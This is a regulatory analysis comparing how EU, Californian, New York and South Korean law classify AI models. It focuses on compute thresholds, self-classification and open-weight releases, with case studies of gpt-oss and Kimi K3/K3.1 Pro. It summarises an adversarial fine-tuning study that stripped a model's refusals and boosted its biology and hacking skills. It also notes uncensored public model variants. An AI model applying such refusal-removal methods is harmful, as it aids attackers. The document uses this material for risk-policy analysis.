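South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. They contain two separate classes, and Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that a single system can fall into both:

- **High-performance AI** depends on training compute. The duty to ensure safety, in Article 32, starts at a cumulative 10^26 FLOP.
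- **High-impact AI** depends mainly on use, under Articles 33 to 35. A bank's tool for screening loan applications is a typical candidate, whatever the size of the model inside it.

In South Korea, as in the United States, developers calculate their own compute to determine whether a system falls in the compute class. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* summarises draft rules that would then require the developer to run a safety programme for as long as the system exists and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

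Counting training compute may already have caused confusion. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily wrote that no model met the standard yet, although Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is five times the threshold. The claim rested either on a different way of counting or on poor figures for foreign models. Either would be a problem for a rule that depends on this one number.

The procedure for high-impact AI is more unusual. A Korean company that builds a loan-screening tool on the hypothetical Model X might be unsure whether the tool is high-impact, because a bank employee makes the final decision.

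1. **The company assesses the tool itself.** It must do this before deployment, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. The ministry's guidelines offer criteria for each sector and examples of self-assessment, but they aren't binding.
2. **It can ask the ministry to confirm the answer.** This is optional, and a company that is sure of its own assessment can skip it.
3. **The ministry examines the case.** It considers the area of use, how severe the risk is and whether the tool could infringe fundamental rights (Asia Business Daily). Baker Botts adds that expert committees may advise it.
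4. **The ministry replies within 30 days.** That limit comes from the draft decree of November 2025. The government said a month later that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.
5. **The company acts on the result.** If the tool is high-impact, the company needs risk management, a plan to protect users, human oversight and documentation, and it must be able to give a meaningful explanation of the tool's decisions. It must also publish the main measures, apart from trade secrets.
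6. **The courts settle any dispute that remains.**

This procedure is more favorable to a company than an EU rebuttal. The company doesn't start with a presumption against it, and it gets an answer within a month. It can also ask about a real doubt without having to argue that its case is exceptional. An EU provider that doesn't know whether to count discarded reinforcement-learning attempts can write to the AI Office but has no right to a ruling by a fixed date, so it would benefit from a similar procedure.

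But a voluntary procedure mostly attracts careful companies. A company that would rather not know its tool's classification can skip the procedure, decide that the tool is low-impact, and launch it. The ministry can investigate reports and complaints, but according to Asia Business Daily, it may drop those made for personal gain, which might include some from competitors. The ministry also promised to suspend fines temporarily, so there was little immediate penalty for misclassifying a tool.

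A ruling is also reliable only if the company describes its product accurately. If the bank later lets the tool reject applicants by itself, the ministry will have ruled on a different product, and the company should presumably assess the tool again.

CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, objected to the draft process for deciding which systems are high-impact and wanted more precise definitions. Imprecise definitions are less of a problem for a company that can get a quick ruling from the ministry. That ruling doesn't help other companies much unless the ministry publishes its reasoning, so they can compare their own products with earlier cases.

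South Korea's procedure for advance rulings covers only high-impact AI. A company whose total training compute is close to 10^26 FLOP can't use it to find out whether its system counts as high-performance. The high-performance category is the part of Korean law that most resembles the EU's model tiers.

### Model X under the four laws

Model X was trained with about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 13 percent of the threshold in the American and Korean laws.

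| | EU | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Model X's position | Higher tier, by presumption | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model | Not high-performance AI |
| What the provider files about the tier | A notification, with a rebuttal if it wants to leave | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Official ruling available in advance | No, only a decision on the rebuttal | No | No | Only on whether a use is high-impact |

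The provider's revenue makes no difference, because the revenue test only matters once a company has passed the compute test. If the same company also had a much larger model, it would be a frontier developer, but its framework and transparency reports would only have to cover the larger model. In Korea, products built on Model X could still be high-impact.

The same split applies to real models. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is above the EU threshold but below the other three.

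### What self-classification saves and loses

For a model like Model X, self-classification avoids nearly all the work of deciding the risk tier. In California, its provider only has to estimate the compute and see that it is well under 10^26. It has none of the EU's notification, rebuttal or interim duties, and the state doesn't need experts to read benchmark forecasts. It is hard to see how an office as small as New York's could rule on models individually.

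Self-classification saves less effort near the threshold, where a company has to answer the same difficult questions as in Europe with less guidance. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 8 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data for it, for a total of 1.03 × 10^26. The EU's guidelines would count the synthetic data. The two state laws have one sentence on what to include, which lists the training run and later modifications but not data generation. The developer could plausibly leave it out, and would not find out whether that was right unless the state took action.

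The penalties may do little to encourage caution. A company with $10 billion in revenue might wrongly consider itself outside both state laws and release three frontier models in a year without a framework or transparency reports. If a court counted four violations and imposed the maximum for each, the company would owe $4 million in California and $10 million in New York, plus $365,000 in New York for a year without registering. The total is about 0.14 percent of its revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover. A company of that size would probably worry more about the publicity than the fines, and the largest developers have little reason to avoid these laws because they already publish frameworks. The risk that a company will wrongly treat itself as exempt is greater with a newer one that would have to build a framework.

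No official in California or New York can designate a dangerous model that falls below the state's compute threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, could designate the hypothetical Model Y, trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, if it turned out to be as good at cyberattacks as the best models available. Under SB 53, even a frontier developer is only "encouraged" to report serious incidents with its smaller models. New York's office can write rules and may add reporting requirements, but it presumably can't change a definition the legislature wrote into the statute.

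California's lawmakers knew about this gap. SB 53 says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The lawmakers chose to spare those companies for now. That was defensible in 2025, but training methods keep improving, and legislatures act slowly compared with the few months it can take for a new model to appear. South Korea may have more room to act, since its draft rules also covered systems "otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", though it is unclear how such a designation would work. The EU's advantage is also mostly theoretical so far, because it has published no designations.

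Some of these differences come from the height of the threshold rather than who applies it. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, Model X would be a frontier model, and its developer could not rebut the classification. The lack of a rebuttal will start to matter in the states as compute gets cheaper and mediocre models pass 10^26. Their developers will have to comply, but a wrong classification will do less harm than in the EU, because publishing reports and following one's own framework costs much less than complying with the EU's higher tier.

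## Classifying a model whose weights will be public

A regulator that puts a model in too low a tier can usually correct the mistake while the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can still add filters or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and keep the trained parameters. Moving the model to a higher tier later gives the developer new duties but doesn't affect the copies other people already have.

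### What a late classification can still change

Suppose the provider of Model Y, the hypothetical model trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, publishes its weights in March 2027 as a lower-tier model. In September, the European Commission designates it because it turned out to match the leading models. The provider loses its open-source exemptions and has to write the missing documentation, assess risks and report serious incidents. But it can't see what people do with their copies, so it may hear of an incident only from the victims. Protecting the published weights from theft would be pointless, and the provider probably doesn't have to try, because the Commission's guidelines quote a recital that requires security throughout a model's life only "if appropriate".

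Designation would matter more for the provider's next release. Later versions that the provider develops from the same pre-training run count as the same model, so it would have to assess the risks of an improved Model Y before publishing those weights.

Oddly, a late designation also lets some companies that modify the model do more training on it without becoming providers. If a company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a substitute limit that depends on the model's tier. Moving Model Y to the higher tier raises this limit a hundredfold, from 3.3 × 10^22 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

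### What the Commission could order

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with the lower tier's duties, put safeguards in place if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer its own commitments.

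These powers are much weaker once the weights have spread:

| Measure | Model on the provider's servers | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Protect every user's requests | Protect only the provider's own service; others can keep using the old version |
| Restriction | Limits who can use the model | Limits new downloads from the provider |
| Withdrawal | Ends the supply | Ends the official supply, but others can share their copies |
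| Recall | Ends existing customers' access | The provider can ask people to delete their copies, but can't make them |

Article 93 also applies only to providers. If a developer uploads its model to somebody else's repository, the European Commission treats the developer, not the repository, as the provider. A large hosting site would probably cooperate with a withdrawal anyway, but the Commission would need some other law to force it to.

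Withdrawal could still limit access to a very large model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, and few people own the hardware to run them. Most would use the model through a hosting company, which might stop offering it after a withdrawal. But a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware. Withdrawal would also limit access less for a model with 10 billion parameters, which would fit on a good laptop.

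As with interim measures, the Commission may need to find a breach before it can order a recall. Recital 164, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, presents restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce providers' duties. Wrongly leaving a model in the lower tier could therefore delay a recall during the days when it would help most.

### Testing what others could make of a model

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights needs to know what other people could modify the model to do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives this reason for testing the modifications a malicious user could feasibly make, including fine-tuning.

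Before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model family, in August 2025, OpenAI tested the larger of the two models by acting as an attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

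They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. This did little damage to its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with 264 hacking exercises, mostly from competitions.

OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, its own model that it had already judged to be below its High threshold, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, the two were about equal. The extra cybersecurity training hardly helped, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after the extra training, gpt-oss did not reach High in either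 biology or cybersecurity.

The study also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download, to measure how much its release would add. On most biology tests, at least one of those models scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. The modified version generally scored highest of the open models, but the researchers had not given the others the same training, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

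This is a much better test for an open release than counting how often the released version refuses. But it has limits, several of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training data was small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out before training. The result also reflects what attackers could do in 2025, but the weights will still be available to later attackers with better methods. And a small developer may not be able to afford such a test.

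### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was well behind the leading models. It gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts.

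Three months later, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with substantially more compute spent on later training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the training data and reinforcement-learning tasks. Before the open release, it removed that material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

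Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without the material on its own benchmark for exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. K3 had solved 33.3 percent. Filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth. The published comparison is useful, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

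Moonshot argued in its defence that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. An outside test broadly supports this. In December, AISI found that K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It was the first open-weight model to do so.

Further training added little hacking ability to gpt-oss, but it seems to have added a great deal to K3. One likely reason is that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so further training had less to add. Moonshot may also have used far more compute than the attacker in OpenAI's study could afford. A fine-tuning test is therefore weak evidence of what a rival company with a larger budget could do with the weights.

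The case also shows how little time a regulator has to act. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. The AI Office has two weeks to process a qualified alert, so even if the scientific panel had sent one on the day of the announcement, the weights could have been public before the Office had to respond.

Outsiders can't tell from compute whether the Kimi models are in the EU's higher tier, because Moonshot's announcement gave no figure. K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the usual formula it would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens:

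10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13

Many large models train on about that much data. If K3 was slightly below the threshold, the extra training for K3.1 Pro could have taken the shared total over it after K3's weights were public.

### Whether filtered data counts in a rebuttal

Removing hacking material from the training data raises the same problem as deleting virology papers. The Commission could treat the removal as a fact about the model's capabilities or as a safeguard, which can't support a rebuttal. Researchers also call it a safeguard. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues whose title describes data filtering as a way to build "tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models.

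The developer's purpose is a poor way to decide. K3's hacking scores were weak for its general ability, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible reason. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained few examples of advanced hacking. If so, K3 lacked the skill by accident, and its provider could presumably have cited the weakness as a fact about the model. It would be strange to reject the same evidence from a company that had removed the examples on purpose.

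A better test is whether further training can restore the ability. If a filtered model still can't do something after serious fine-tuning, the provider has good evidence about its capabilities. If a week of cheap training brings the ability back, the filtering mainly limits the model as published, and the Commission has good reason to ignore it. Moonshot's comparison can't settle this for K3.1 Pro because it measures what filtering removed, not what others could restore.

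The provider also has to show that filtering worked. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an otherwise similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. A description of the deleted data would therefore be weak evidence without test results.

The legal question makes little difference for K3.1 Pro. The released model solved 81 percent of the hacking tasks and came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, so Moonshot could hardly argue that it was far behind the most advanced models.

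### Who is responsible for a modified copy

The original provider is responsible for the model it published and for its own later versions. Most others who modify the model stay far below the one-third limit above which they would become providers themselves, because changing a model's behaviour takes much less compute than training it. Wallace and colleagues note that many open models already have public "uncensored" versions.

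Suppose the provider of the hypothetical Model X publishes its weights. The limit for a modifier is then about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and that much compute would cost about $3 million at Erben and colleagues' rough price. An attacker with a budget like the one in OpenAI's study could therefore remove the refusals, add specialist skills and stay below the limit. A criminal who keeps the modified copy private wouldn't be a provider in any case, because a provider has to place a model on the market.

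The Commission could argue that removing the refusals significantly changes systemic risk, however little compute it takes. But then a hobbyist who uploaded an uncensored Model X might have the duties of a systemic-risk provider, including continuous risk assessment, which would be unrealistic.

The original provider should therefore take more of the responsibility before release. The European Commission assigns responsibility to those who make large changes to a model because the original provider can't reasonably foresee those changes. This implies that the provider can foresee ordinary fine-tuning and should include it in its own risk assessment, much as OpenAI did.

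A developer outside the EU may be able to pass this responsibility on. If the developer clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider. A small European software firm could then have to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model that it didn't train and can't fully document. People in the EU could still download the weights, even if the licence prohibited it.

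### Early caution or room for open developers

The case for classifying open models early and cautiously is that if the Commission wrongly leaves a dangerous model in the lower tier, nobody can get the weights back once they are public. A provider wrongly placed in the higher tier loses money and time, but the Commission can release it later. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in offensive hacking, and its December results suggest that the gap has broadly held. So when a closed model reaches a dangerous level, regulators have a rough idea of when to expect an open one to reach it. They can use those months to prepare, but only if they know which developers are training such models.

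Developers of open models have a reasonable objection to a presumption based on compute. If Model X is far behind both the leading closed models and several models that anyone can already download, delaying its release would hardly hinder an attacker, but its provider would have to pay for safety and security work designed for much stronger models. Open models also have benefits. AISI mentions private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks and safety research, and Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

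An open model can still do harm even if it is behind the leading closed models. K3.1 Pro is months behind them, yet it gave the public a level of hacking ability that no earlier open model had shown in AISI's tests. A closed model with the same ability would at least have its developer's filters and monitoring. The AI Act's rules for assigning a tier don't account for this difference. The presumption depends on compute, and none of the seven criteria in Annex XIII is about whether the weights will be public.

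It would be more useful to compare an open release with the best models people can already download than with the best closed models. Caution matters far more when a model would become the strongest open one in a dangerous field than when it would be the tenth strongest. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any of them seeming like a large step. The Commission would therefore also need a fixed limit on dangerous abilities, with fine-tuned versions tested against it before the weights are published.
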